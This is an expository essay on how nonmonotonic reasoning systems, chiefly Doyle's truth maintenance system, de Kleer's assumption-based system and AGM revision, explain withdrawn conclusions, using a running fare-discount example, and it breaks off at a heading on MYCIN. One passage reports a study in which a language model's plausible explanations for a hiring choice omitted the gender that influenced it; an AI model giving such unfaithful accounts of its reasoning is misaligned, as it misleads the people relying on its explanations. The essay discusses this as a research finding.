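# How logic systems explain a withdrawn conclusion, and whether the explanation is faithful

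## Withdrawn conclusions and faithful explanations

Nonmonotonic reasoning, also called defeasible reasoning, is reasoning in which new information can remove conclusions as well as add them. Most everyday reasoning works this way. For example, a traveller who sees no delay on the departure board concludes that the train is on time, then drops that conclusion when a guard announces a fault on the line. Philosophers have studied the subject since Aristotle. It also became a branch of computer science in the late 1970s, when John McCarthy, Raymond Reiter, Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle tried to give it rules as exact as those of classical logic in mathematics.

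A program that reasons in this way will sometimes withdraw a conclusion it held before. Someone whose benefit, diagnosis or bus fare depends on that conclusion may then want to know why. The explanation they get can be clear, convincing and even true as far as it goes, yet not match what happened inside the program. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the result. The word "faithful" can be ambiguous, because an explanation may match the program's rules but not the steps it took.

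### How a conclusion falls

Classical logic is monotonic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) defines this to mean that if a set of premises Σ yields a conclusion φ, then Σ together with any further premises also yields φ. Defeasible inference lacks this property. From "Tweety is a bird" and "birds usually fly", one infers that Tweety flies, but one withdraws that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin, even though both premises still hold. The Encyclopedia of Language and Linguistics' *Non-monotonic inference* (2005) treats withdrawing a conclusion while keeping every original premise as the defining feature of all non-monotonic inference.

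Some conclusions are withdrawn simply because a premise was removed. If someone deletes an axiom that a theorem rests on, the theorem loses its proof. This happens even in classical logic, because monotony only guarantees that adding premises won't remove conclusions. Researchers on belief change, who follow a 1985 paper by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, distinguish three operations. *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2014) describes them as expansion, which adds information without checking for consistency; contraction, which removes information; and revision, which adds information while preserving consistency and may require dropping older information.

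Exceptions work differently because they often undermine an assumption that nobody wrote down. Suppose a travel agent searches a flight database, finds no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk, and tells the client that there is none. No entry states this, so the agent is relying on the closed-world assumption that anything the database does not list is false. Adding a direct flight between the two cities to the database would overturn the answer.

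Suppose one office lists Ada as living in the city and working at the hospital, another lists her as living elsewhere and working at the hospital, and a third record, on a different matter, shows a Sunday bus. In classical logic, any conclusion follows from these records because they contradict each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in the abstract a more cautious method, which uses the largest consistent selections of records. Here there are two, each pairing one office's record with the bus record. A strict policy keeps only what follows from the records common to all selections, which here is the bus. A looser policy keeps whatever follows from each selection on its own, so it also keeps Ada's hospital job, on which both offices agree. Her residence is withdrawn under both policies, but her job is withdrawn only under the strict one, so an explanation of why the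 job was withdrawn is incomplete if it mentions the conflicting records but not the policy.

A reasoner can also withdraw a conclusion because a stronger reason supports the opposite one. "Penguins usually don't fly" takes priority over "birds usually fly" because it is more specific. Lawyers prefer the higher-ranking statute, or the later one, and an investigator may prefer the more reliable source. Sometimes no such principle applies. In the standard example, Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican; Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not. A skeptical reasoner then concludes neither that Nixon is a pacifist nor that he isn't, so for such a reasoner an opposing reason can defeat a conclusion without being stronger.

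All these cases require new information of some kind, but a reasoner can also withdraw an inference without any, by further analysing what it already has and finding an inconsistency. John Pollock, a philosopher who built theories of defeasible reasoning, called this its diachronic side. This can happen in programs, because they take time to derive conclusions and a later step may undo an earlier one.

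The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* recounts Pollock's distinction between two kinds of defeater, a defeater being information that overturns a conclusion. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to believe the opposite, while an undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in the case at hand. Suppose someone sees a red-looking wall and infers that it is red. The painter's word that the wall is white rebuts the inference. Learning that all the light in the room is red only undercuts it, because red walls also look red in red light, so the news is not evidence of another colour. After a successful rebuttal the reasoner believes that the wall is not red, but after the undercutting the reasoner has no view about its colour. An explanation that describes an undercut conclusion as a rebutted one therefore misdescribes what the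 reasoner believes.

### Ada's fare

A small example will serve for all the systems that follow. A city transport office gives residents a discount unless they hold an employer's pass. As a logic program the rule looks like this:

discount(x) ← registered(x), not pass(x)

Here "not pass(x)" is true when there is no pass for x on record, which is the closed-world assumption again.

| Day | Residence registration | Employer's pass | Discount |
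|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | valid | none on record | yes |
| Tuesday | valid | on record | no |
| Friday | lapsed | on record | no |

On Monday Ada is a registered resident with no pass on record, so she gets the discount. On Tuesday her employer issues her a pass, the office enters it, and the fare engine withdraws the discount. On Friday her registration lapses, and her fare does not change.

Tuesday's withdrawal is nonmonotonic in the strict sense because information was only added to the file. The pass is an undercutting defeater because it stops the rule from supporting a discount for Ada without providing an argument against one. (If a second rule required pass holders to pay the full fare, the pass would also be a rebutting defeater.) Friday's lapse removes a premise, so Ada would have lost the discount in any logic if she had still had it.

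On Tuesday, the same answer explained why Ada lost the discount, what was keeping it from her, and what she would have to change to get it back. By Friday, the three answers differ. The pass caused the withdrawal, but the pass and her lapsed registration are now each enough to block the discount. To get it back, Ada must both give up the pass and renew her registration.

The last two answers are formally related. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, studied classifiers that can be written out in logic, and the fare rule is a very small one with two yes-or-no inputs. Their answer to "Why?" is a minimal set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are. Their answer to "Why not?" is a minimal set of inputs whose change can alter the output. They proved that each kind of answer consists of the minimal hitting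 sets of the other, where a hitting set takes at least one member from every set in a collection. On Friday the sufficient sets are {pass} and {lapse}, and their minimal hitting set is {pass, lapse}, so Ada has to change both. On Monday the roles were reversed, because the discount depended on both facts together and a change in either would have ended it.

Neither of these answers mentions Tuesday. One can compute both from the rule and the facts as they stand on Friday, without knowing that Ada ever had a discount. The question about the withdrawal is a T-contrast, a term from Van Bouwel and Weber that Miller uses in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explaining. A T-contrast asks why a thing has one property at one time and a different one at another, as in "Why did I have the discount on Monday and not on Tuesday?"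 A P-contrast is between two properties at a single time, as in "Why do I pay the full fare rather than the reduced one?" An O-contrast is between two objects, as in "Why do I pay the full fare when my neighbour doesn't?" People who ask "why no discount?" may mean any of these, and they seldom say which.

The same survey describes the causal pattern behind the trouble, which psychologists call pre-emption. For example, a man presses the remote control that would have unlocked his car, but his wife has already unlocked it with the key. Friday's lapse corresponds to the remote control, and the pass to the key. The familiar test for a cause is whether the effect would have been absent without it. This test gives the wrong result for Friday's fare, because Ada would be paying the full fare on Friday even without the pass. Applied to the change on Tuesday, the test identifies the pass as the cause.

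### Faithful, plausible, correct

The standard definition of faithfulness in research on language technology comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. Builders of expert systems had already asked for much the same thing as faithfulness, which they called fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse faithfulness with plausibility. They give the example of a judge who reads a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend. A convincing explanation that is wrong about the program would leave the judge worse off than no explanation.

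They argue that asking people whether an explanation looks good therefore cannot test its faithfulness. People who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Checking whether explanations improve people's work does not test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the right outputs and distrust the wrong ones, and their work would improve, even though the highlighting was unrelated to how the system reached its outputs.

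An explanation can be faithful even when the conclusion is incorrect. Suppose a clerk files another woman's pass under Ada's name. The engine wrongly withdraws the discount, but the explanation "there is a pass on record for you" is still faithful, and Ada needs it to get the mistake corrected. Jacovi and Goldberg accordingly bar any test of faithfulness that relies on human-supplied right answers. However, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, list one evaluation that counts a case as faithful only if the answer and the reasoning are both correct. They also warn that the word is sometimes used for text that agrees with the model's input. A language model that turns a solver's output into prose may be faithful in this sense even if the prose reveals nothing about the model's own processing.

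The 2020 definition is still in use. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adopts it and adds that nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly, so researchers use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree. Two recent definitions include such a test. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) define an explanation as faithful to the extent that the factors it implies were influential are the ones that actually were. They measure a factor's influence by changing it and leaving the rest alone. Their opening example shows that a plausible explanation can be unfaithful. A model choosing between two candidates for a nursing job preferred the woman about as often after the candidates' genders were swapped, but its plausible explanations never mentioned gender.

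Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from prediction. A faithful explanation should help an observer foresee what the model will do on related inputs. If the observer's accuracy is A without the explanation and B with it, their score is

(B − A) / (1 − A),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. An observer who goes from 80 to 85 per cent has gained a quarter of what there was to gain. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no help, and a negative score means that the explanation misleads.

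The first of these measures handles Ada's Friday poorly. She still pays the full fare if only her pass or only her registration is changed, so by the one-at-a-time method neither fact has any influence, and an explanation that cites either would count as citing something irrelevant. Mayne and colleagues object that single changes miss interactions between factors, and they allow test inputs to differ from the original in up to two features. Ada's Friday and Monday differ in exactly two. On their account, the explanation "your registration has lapsed" still does badly, but for a better reason. An observer who took it as the whole explanation would wrongly expect the discount to return when she renewed her registration.

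Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption, usually unstated, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They report this as common practice and do not endorse it. The assumption is false for rule-based systems such as fare engines. Two engines can match on every passenger's fare but reach it by different steps. One may look up the registration first and stop if it has lapsed, while another may start with the pass and stop if it finds one.

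### What an explanation can be faithful to

"The reasoning process" therefore covers several things, and in a system with explicit rules one can tell them apart.

An explanation may be faithful to the rules and facts, in which case it gives a derivation, a chain of rules and facts from which the result follows, whether or not the engine went through it in that order. It may be faithful to the steps the engine took, in which case it matches the trace, the record of those steps, including failed attempts. Or it may be faithful to the event, the change in the information that caused a conclusion to be withdrawn.

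Suppose Ada asks on Friday evening why she lost her discount, and the system answers, "You have no discount because your registration has lapsed." This is true under the rules and facts, since a lapsed registration is enough to require the full fare. It also matches the engine's steps if the engine checks the registration first, because its latest run stopped there and never checked the pass. But it is false as an account of how she lost the discount, which happened on Tuesday, when her registration was in order. Misled by the answer, she may renew the registration and find that nothing changes, or dispute Wednesday's fare on the grounds that she was still a resident.

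With the other engine, which checks the pass first, the sentence would still be true to the rules and facts, but it would fail the tests for steps and event. "You have no discount because there is a pass on record" would pass all three tests with that engine, though partly by luck, because its latest run checked the pass for reasons unrelated to what happened on Tuesday.

No method can recover the event that caused the withdrawal from Friday's file alone. Suppose the registration had lapsed on Tuesday and the employer had issued the pass on Friday. The rule and the facts on Friday evening would be the same, but the cause of the withdrawal would be the lapse. A method that uses only the present rules and facts must give the same answer in both histories, so if it names a single cause, it is wrong in one of them. A label that marks the discount as "out", as in Doyle's truth maintenance system,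 is by itself compatible with both histories. To identify the cause, the system must keep some information about the past, such as dated entries, a stored earlier state or a log.

A stored earlier state may not be enough if it is the wrong one. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón, 2025) defines three kinds of explanation for why an agent's conclusions change over time. The definitions are for networks of weighted arguments, but they also apply here. A sufficient explanation is a set of changes that would have produced the new result without the others. A counterfactual explanation is a set of changes that produces the new result and whose reversal, with the other changes left in place, would bring back the old one. A necessary explanation is a set of changes at least one of which had to occur. Between Monday and Tuesday, the pass is an explanation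 of all three kinds. Between Monday and Friday, the pass and the lapse are each sufficient, while the minimal counterfactual explanation and the minimal necessary one both contain the two together. The second comparison can't single out the pass as the cause, because that depends on the order of the changes, which two snapshots taken before and after both changes don't show.

An explanation can also properly target something other than the event. Someone auditing the fare rules wants the derivation, a programmer fixing a faulty engine wants the steps, and Ada may care mostly about how to get her discount back. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* reserves the word "justification" for an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how anybody reached it. An appeal tribunal may require exactly that kind of account. Computer scientists also use "justification" more neutrally,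 for any recorded or computed set of reasons. It is a mistake to explain one target to someone who asked about another.

### Taking back what one has told someone

The discussion so far has treated a conclusion as internal to the system, but often the system has also reported it to someone. Logicians use "retraction" for withdrawing a conclusion, while philosophers of language use it for a speaker taking back something they told a listener. A program can withdraw a conclusion without telling the person who received it.

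Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026) formalize the speaker's act in *Honest but Wrong*. At step 0, a speaker asserts something it believes. At step 1, its beliefs may have changed. If it still believes what it asserted, the assertion is maintained. If it no longer does, but thinks the listener still finds the assertion credible, it can perform an act called *disconfirm*. The assertion then counts as retracted if the speaker performs the act, and as not retracted otherwise. *Disconfirm* comes from a standard for messages between software agents. A sender uses it to tell a receiver that something the receiver believes, or is unsure about, is false.

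In an example from Icard and colleagues, a legal assistant relies on an outdated rule and tells a client that she has 30 days to appeal, when the true limit is 15. The statement is false, but it satisfies a duty of honesty that judges each utterance by what the speaker believed when making it. Icard and colleagues prove that such a duty never requires the assistant to correct the mistake later. They therefore add a duty of persistent honesty, which forbids leaving a listener with a belief that the speaker has given up. A calculation of consequences also requires the correction while the client can still meet the deadline. After that, the calculation no longer favors correcting the mistake, but persistent honesty still requires it.

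Suppose the transport office's app told Ada on Monday that she travels at the discount, and on Tuesday the engine withdraws that conclusion. Unless someone tells her, she will board on Wednesday still believing it. Monday's message was true when the app sent it, so Ada needs to be told of a change, whereas the client needs a correction. But if her employer had issued the pass a week earlier and the office had not entered it until Tuesday, Monday's message would have been honest but false, like the assistant's. The explanation "Your discount ended on Tuesday" would then be faithful to what happened in the engine but wrong about when Ada's entitlement ended.

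A *disconfirm* does not include a reason. Icard and colleagues leave open how the speaker came to hold the new beliefs. An office could therefore fully meet the duty of persistent honesty by telling Ada that she no longer has the discount, without mentioning the pass.

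## Doyle's truth maintenance system

Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that is one of two parts of a larger reasoner. The other part, the problem solver, contains the knowledge about a subject, such as meetings, circuits or fares, and draws the inferences. It passes each inference to the truth maintenance system, or TMS, which stores it and works out which statements currently have support. McAllester, in *Truth Maintenance*, a survey of the field's first twelve years, considered the idea of a separate TMS module more important than any of Doyle's technical mechanisms.

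Doyle's program would use the stored inferences to update its beliefs. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977), a one-page summary of the project, also called them "the basic material of explanations". An explanation taken from the store therefore reports the same data that the program used to decide what to believe. This is a strong guarantee of faithfulness for a conclusion that the program holds, but a weaker one for a conclusion that it has withdrawn.

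### Nodes and their reasons

Every statement that the program might believe has a node. A node is *in* if it currently has at least one valid reason, and *out* if it has none. These labels do not mean true and false. A statement and its denial have separate nodes, and both are *out* when the program has no valid reason for either.

The usual kind of reason is a support-list justification, written (SL inlist outlist). It is valid when every node in the inlist is in and every node in the outlist is out. If both lists are empty, the justification is always valid, and the node it supports is a premise. Doyle calls a node an assumption if its current supporting justification has a nonempty outlist, because belief in the node then depends partly on a lack of belief in something else.

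One of Doyle's examples is a program that schedules a meeting. In simplified form, its nodes are:

| Node | Statement | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The meeting is on Wednesday | (SL (2)) |
| 2 | The meeting is not on Wednesday | none yet |
| 3 | The meeting is at 1 p.m. | (SL (1)) |

At first, node 2 has no justification, so it is out. That makes node 1, the assumption about Wednesday, valid, and node 3, the 1 p.m. conclusion, follows from it. Then a scheduling rule supplies a justification for node 2, which goes in. Node 1 loses its only support and goes out, and node 3 goes out with it. The program withdraws the 1 p.m. conclusion because it has lost its support, not because anything has shown that 1 p.m. is wrong.

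The new information rebuts the Wednesday assumption but only undercuts the conclusion about the time. The TMS handles both in the same way because it never processes the statements attached to its nodes. A program that explains the two withdrawals must get this distinction from the problem solver, which represents node 2 as the denial of node 1.

### The record for an out node

When a node is in, the TMS marks one valid justification as the node's current support and records the nodes in that justification as its supporting nodes. A reader can trace these back to premises and assumptions, and check the resulting non-circular argument like a proof.

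There is no corresponding argument for a node that is out. On Doyle's account, no reason can make a node out; it is out because every justification it has fails, or because it has none. The TMS picks from each justification one node that makes it fail, either an inlist node that is out or an outlist node that is in. It records these as the supporting nodes, so the explanation of an out node is a list of the ways its justifications fail. Doyle says that an out node has no antecedents, which are the nodes that make up the argument for a believed node.

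Recording one failing node per justification is enough for Doyle's purpose, which is to let the program determine when to re-examine a conclusion. As long as that node keeps its label, the justification stays invalid and the TMS does not need to check it again. The record is less suited to explaining to a person what happened, as applying the procedure to the fare example shows.

### Ada's fare, event by event

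Doyle described his algorithm in prose. Beck rewrote its core as pseudocode in *Reviewing Justification-based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective* (2017) and treated each justification as a rule of a logic program. The fare rule becomes the justification (SL (registered) (pass)) for the node *discount*.

An update starts when someone adds a justification to a node. If the node is already in, the TMS stores the justification and stops. If the node is out and the new justification fails, the TMS adds one failing node to its record and stops. Otherwise it collects the node and every other node whose recorded support depends on it, directly or through a chain, then clears their labels and support records and works them out again. Ada's case requires both adding and removing a justification, but Beck points out that Doyle provided no explicit way to remove one. Beck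 adds a procedure for removal that works in much the same way.

On Monday, *registered* is in as a premise and *pass* is out. The justification for *discount* is valid, so *discount* is in, with *registered* and *pass* as its supporting nodes.

On Tuesday the office enters the pass as a premise. Because *pass* is one of the supporting nodes of *discount*, the TMS collects and clears both nodes, which deletes the record of what supported the discount on Monday. It then labels *pass* in. The discount's only justification now fails, and *pass* is the only node that makes it fail, so the TMS labels *discount* out.

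On Friday the office removes the premise for *registered*. The TMS searches for nodes whose recorded support includes *registered*. The record for *discount* included it on Monday, but since Tuesday has contained only *pass*. So the TMS labels *registered* "out" and never visits *discount*.

Suppose the employer cancels the pass the following Monday. The TMS clears *pass* and *discount* again. It labels *pass* out and re-examines the discount's justification, which still fails, this time because *registered* is out. The discount is still out, but its record has changed.

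| Event | Nodes re-examined | Discount | Recorded support for the discount's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: resident, no pass | all | in | registered, pass |
| Tuesday: pass issued | pass, discount | out | pass |
| Friday: registration lapses | registered | out | pass |
| Next Monday: pass cancelled | pass, discount | out | registered |

On Friday evening the record happens to identify the event that ended Ada's discount. If the lapse had come on Tuesday and the pass on Friday, the record would contain *registered* instead, so it distinguishes two histories that the label "out" alone does not. It can do so only because nothing has yet caused the TMS to re-examine the discount. Once the cancellation does, the record correctly describes the present obstacle but contains nothing about Tuesday.

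The record can even point to the wrong event. If the employer issues Ada another pass a week later, the TMS labels *pass* in but does not revisit *discount*, because the record for *discount* contains only *registered*. The facts are the same as on Friday, with a valid pass and a lapsed registration, but the record now contains *registered* instead of *pass*. Someone who read it as history would conclude that Ada lost her discount because her registration lapsed.

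The record is also incomplete as advice, because it contains only one of Friday's two obstacles. The explanation does not mention Ada's registration until she has given up the pass.

When more than one rule can support a conclusion, the record may not identify the cause of a withdrawal, even immediately afterwards. Suppose the city also gives the discount to students, and Ada is not a student. Her discount then has two justifications. On Tuesday neither holds, so the TMS records *pass* and *student*, although only the pass changed that day. Ada's not being a student explains why the other rule did not keep the discount in place, but the record does not distinguish this standing absence from the change that caused the withdrawal.

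At the end of an update, Doyle's procedure compares each node's new label with its old one, and it can call functions that the problem solver supplies for changes from in to out and from out to in. The TMS does not keep the result of the comparison, but a fare engine could use these functions to write a dated log and answer Ada's question from it on any later day.

### Coins and circles

In the sequence above, only one condition failed each time the TMS examined the discount's justification, so it never had to choose which one to record. When several fail, Doyle's account lets it pick any of them. Beck's pseudocode flips a coin to decide whether to search first for a required node that is out or for an exception that is in.

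Suppose the office restarts the fare engine on Friday night and loads the facts before the rules. By the time the program loads the discount rule, Ada's registration has lapsed and her pass is on file. The program records one of the two, chosen by coin toss. Either explanation is faithful to the rules and to the program's latest steps, but neither is connected to what happened on Tuesday. Two restarts with the same file could give Ada different explanations for the same fare.

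The TMS may also record a condition as failed before establishing that it has. Beck explains that when the TMS cannot find a condition that has definitely failed, it uses a node whose label is still unknown and provisionally treats it as out. If the node turns out to be in, the TMS clears the affected nodes and tries again. In *An Assumption-based TMS*, de Kleer (1986) complained that a statement's label may switch between in and out many times before such a system settles. The final record contains none of this, so it is not a full trace.

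Provisional entries can produce a circular explanation, as in one of Beck's worked examples. Suppose the city accepts Ada's address if the hospital lists it, and the hospital accepts it if the city does. The city also accepts any address to which nobody has objected. At first no one objects, so both offices list her. Then someone objects, which leaves the two listings supported only by each other, and Doyle's system forbids circular support for a belief. The TMS examines the hospital's listing first and marks it as out, recording the city's listing as the failing node. It then marks the city's listing as out, recording the hospital's listing and the objection. The explanation for the hospital's listing therefore refers to the city's, and part of the explanation for the city's refers back to the hospital's. The ban on circular support doesn't prevent this because it applies only to arguments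 for believing something, and the record for an out node is not such an argument.

The order in which rules arrive can affect which beliefs the system accepts. Suppose the rules are "a unless b" and "b unless a". If "a unless b" arrives first, *a* goes in, and the second rule then fails because *a* is in. If the order is reversed, *b* goes in and *a* stays out. Both outcomes satisfy Doyle's conditions, and both are what logicians now call stable models of the rules. In the first case, the recorded explanation is that *a* is in because *b* is out, and *b* is out because *a* is in. This is correct as a derivation, but it omits the order of arrival, which decided the outcome.

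Beck also found cases in which the procedure itself fails. Given only the rule "x unless x", it labels *x* "in" (believed) and records *x* as its own support, although no acceptable set of beliefs exists for that rule. The record is faithful, since it shows the mistaken step the procedure took, and this at least helps a programmer find the mistake.

### Contradictions and culprits

Besides withdrawing conclusions whose support has failed, Doyle's system can withdraw an assumption that leads to a contradiction when combined with others. The TMS does not interpret statements, so the problem solver has to mark a node as a contradiction. If that node comes in, dependency-directed backtracking traces the argument for it back to the underlying assumptions and defeats one of them. Older programs undid their most recent choice, even when it had nothing to do with the failure.

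Doyle's example is another meeting, preferably at 10 a.m. in room 813, with room 801 as the alternative. The program assumes 10 a.m. as long as it has no reason to believe another time, and it assumes room 813 as long as room 801 is out. Room 813 then turns out to be already booked at 10 a.m., so the problem solver creates a contradiction node with the two assumptions in its inlist.

The backtracker traces the contradiction to both assumptions and creates a node, called a *nogood*, which records that 10 a.m. and room 813 cannot go together. It picks one assumption as the culprit, here the room, and removes it by giving room 801 a justification with the nogood and the 10 a.m. assumption in its inlist. Room 801 goes in, so room 813 goes out, and so does the contradiction.

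If the nogood depended on the contradiction in the ordinary way, it would disappear as soon as the contradiction did, and the program would have no record of the clash to keep it from repeating the mistake. Doyle therefore introduced the conditional-proof justification, written (CP consequent inhypotheses outhypotheses), which supports a node if the consequent would hold whenever the inhypotheses are in and the outhypotheses are out. With this justification, the nogood depends on the fact that a contradiction follows from the two assumptions, so it stays in after one of them is withdrawn.

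This program's stored reason for giving up room 813 is that the meeting is at 10 a.m. and that this time clashes with the room. If it had given up the time instead, the stored reason would have been that the meeting is in room 813 and that this room clashes with the time. The two reasons are equally good. Each explains why one assumption had to go once the other was kept, but not why the other was kept. In Doyle's example, the program chose arbitrarily which assumption to give up, and a full explanation would include that fact, but the stored reason omits it.

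*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals 2026), a survey, describes the system as identifying the minimal set of assumptions that must be retracted. This is too strong in the meeting example, because neither assumption in particular had to be retracted. The 1979 procedure picks one, checks whether the contradiction has disappeared, and repeats if it hasn't.

The backtracker's choice is still partly guided. Doyle (1992) explains in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* that it sorts the assumptions by how they depend on one another and considers only those at the top of that order. It never gives up a premise. If the argument for a contradiction contains no assumptions, the contradiction remains. An explanation could report these restrictions, but they are part of the backtracking procedure, and the justification that the procedure writes does not include them.

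Sometimes the backtracker has only one assumption it can withdraw. When the meeting example continues, room 801 also proves unusable. The choice of 801 rests on a single assumption, the time, so the backtracker withdraws 10 a.m. That removes the reason for room 801, and room 813 comes back in. This time the stored reason fully explains the withdrawal, because there was no other candidate. Room 813 is now in for the same reason as at the start, that room 801 is out, and its support record doesn't show that it was ever withdrawn.

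Beck left backtracking out of the formalisation because the justifications it adds are new rules, and beliefs acceptable under the enlarged set may not be acceptable under the original one. "If the meeting is at 10 a.m., use room 801" is such a rule. An explanation that cites it is faithful to the network as it now stands, but the rule is not in the office's own regulations.

### Reasons that the system never reads

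The TMS works with lists of nodes, which mean little to a reader. Doyle's justifications therefore also have an external form, such as "modus ponens from A and A implies B". The TMS stores this form only so that the problem solver can build explanations from it.

The guarantee that the explanation and the reasoning share the same data does not cover this external form, which is designed to be plausible but is faithful only if the programmer wrote it carefully. Suppose the programmer labels Ada's fare justification "Residents under 65 travel at a discount unless they hold a pass", but the inlist contains only *registered*. The system will compute every fare as before and report no error, but every explanation will mention an age limit that played no part in the result.

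An explanation can also be too long. Doyle imagines a voting machine that has to explain why John F. Kennedy won the presidential election and begins to list everyone who voted for him. The questioner wants the national totals, then perhaps the totals by state, and individual votes only if pressed. Conditional proofs can produce such explanations by removing chosen intermediate nodes from an argument and connecting the conclusion directly to nodes further back. Doyle had written in 1977 that results at one level of detail can then rest on reasons independent of the levels below.

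Such a summary is faithful to the rules if the conclusion follows from what remains, but it deliberately leaves out some of the steps that were taken. This does little harm while the conclusion stands, but an omitted step may be the reason the conclusion is later withdrawn. Suppose the fare engine infers a verified address from Ada's registration, and the discount from the address, and the app shortens this to "you are registered, so you get the discount". If the address check fails, Ada will see that her registration is still valid and her discount is gone, and the explanation she had on Monday won't help her understand why.

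Doyle's original system had to believe everything its recorded reasons supported and nothing else. Later designs relaxed this rule. The 1992 paper describes one, by Doyle and Michael Wellman, that uses its reasons to revise beliefs only when this seems convenient. The paper also recommends separating the recording of reasons for explanation from the requirement that every belief rest on them. That may be sensible engineering, but it gives up the best argument for trusting the record. If a program can keep or drop a belief without consulting the recorded reason, that reason may be good and yet not be why the program kept or dropped the belief.

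### De Kleer's sets of assumptions

Johan de Kleer worked on programs that find faults in electronic circuits, where it is useful to compare several contradictory hypotheses at once. But Doyle's system holds only one set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer also objected that it cannot return to an earlier state, because it has no useful notion of an overall state. Ada has the same difficulty, since on Friday she is asking about Monday and Tuesday.

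De Kleer's assumption-based system labels each statement with the sets of assumptions under which it holds, keeping each set as small as possible. If a statement follows from A and B together, and also from C alone, its label is {A, B}, {C}. To find out whether the statement holds in a given situation, the system checks whether the assumptions made there include one of these sets.

Ada's discount depends on two assumptions: R, that her registration is valid, and N, that she has no pass. Its label is therefore {R, N}. The situation is {R, N} on Monday, {R} on Tuesday, and the empty set on Friday. The label stays the same, and the system never retracts anything. Comparing the label with Friday's situation shows that both R and N are missing, so Ada learns about both obstacles together. The label contains no dates, so the office can find which change removed the discount only if it has kept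 Monday's and Tuesday's situations itself.

De Kleer's system does not have to choose a default to retract when it finds a contradiction. In his example, one default leads to b, another leads to d, and the two together lead to e. If b and d are incompatible, the system records the pair of defaults as a nogood and removes it from the label of e, which becomes empty. Both b and d keep their labels. In the meeting example, 10 a.m. and room 813 would both remain available, and the system would withdraw only conclusions that depend on both. The nogood fully explains these withdrawals, because the system makes no arbitrary choice. Someone still has to decide when and where to meet, and the nogood does not explain that decision.

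There can be 2ⁿ combinations of n assumptions, and McAllester notes that a single label may contain exponentially many minimal sets. An explanation that listed them all would be complete but useless to most readers.

### Revision by preference

AGM, the 1985 theory of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, does not record the reasons for beliefs. In its standard form, a belief state is a set of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences. One criticism that Almeida and Casals list is that nothing in such a set shows where a belief came from, so a derived belief looks the same as a basic one.

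When a belief has to be removed, logic alone does not determine which other beliefs to give up with it. Someone who believes α and β and has to stop believing "α and β" can give up either one. AGM therefore needs a preference between them. Gärdenfors's version uses an ordering called epistemic entrenchment, in which the less entrenched belief is given up first.

Doyle's 1992 paper discusses an example from Gärdenfors. Someone believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and hence that Oscar is wearing his hat. They then give up the belief that it is raining. "It is raining" is logically equivalent to the conjunction of "it is raining or Oscar is wearing his hat" and "it is raining or Oscar is not wearing his hat", so they must give up at least one of these. They keep the belief that Oscar is wearing his hat if the first is more entrenched, and give it up if the second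 is.

Ada's case on Tuesday works the same way once "Ada has no pass" is an explicit belief. The office must give up that belief before it can accept that she has a pass. The belief is equivalent to the conjunction of two conditionals, "if Ada has a pass, she gets the discount" and "if Ada has a pass, she doesn't get the discount". On Monday the office trivially believed both, because it believed she had no pass. If the first conditional is more entrenched, the office still believes she gets the discount. If the second is more entrenched, it believes she doesn't. If they are equally entrenched, the office gives up both and has no view about the discount.

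The explanation of the withdrawal is then that the office held "with a pass, no discount" more firmly than "with a pass, still a discount". This is faithful to how the theory produces the result. But AGM takes the ordering as given, so it does not explain why the office held one more firmly than the other. People can draw on familiar principles for settling conflicts, such as specificity, recency and the authority of a source, but Doyle doubts there is always a rational way to combine these into a single ordering.

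Gärdenfors replied that the ordering already contains the reasons. On a definition due to Wolfgang Spohn, one belief is a reason for another if giving up the first means giving up the second as well. In the example, rain is a reason for the hat if giving up the belief about rain means giving up the belief about the hat. Doyle objects that the definition allows circles, as Gärdenfors admitted, in which α is a reason for β, β for γ, and γ for α. He also objects that it fails when a belief has two independent reasons. If Ada qualifies for a discount both as a resident and as a student, she keeps it when either one alone is withdrawn, so under the definition neither is a reason for the discount. The one-at-a-time tests of influence failed in the same way on the two obstacles on Friday. A TMS avoids this problem because it stores the two justifications separately.

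Gärdenfors also argues that keeping track of reasons takes far more work than it is worth, since people seldom withdraw a justification once they have it. Doyle answers that if an ordering captured everything in the reasons, keeping it up to date would take about as much work as keeping the reasons. Both accept the psychological evidence, introduced to the debate by Gilbert Harman, that people rarely remember why they believe something and often go on believing it after the original evidence has been discredited. For Harman and Gärdenfors, this counts against reason-keeping as a theory of human belief. For someone building a fare engine, it is closer to an argument for recording reasons, because the clerk who entered the pass may not remember it by Friday.

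The original AGM postulates also don't constrain how one change should depend on earlier ones. Almeida and Casals describe later work that classifies methods for repeated change by how much of the history of changes they store. Some store none and some store all of it, but most store only part, which is too little to restore an earlier state. If Ada's office used a method that stores only part of the history, it could explain Friday's beliefs by Friday's ordering, but it could not recover Monday's beliefs from Friday's.

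## MYCIN and explanations rebuilt after the fact

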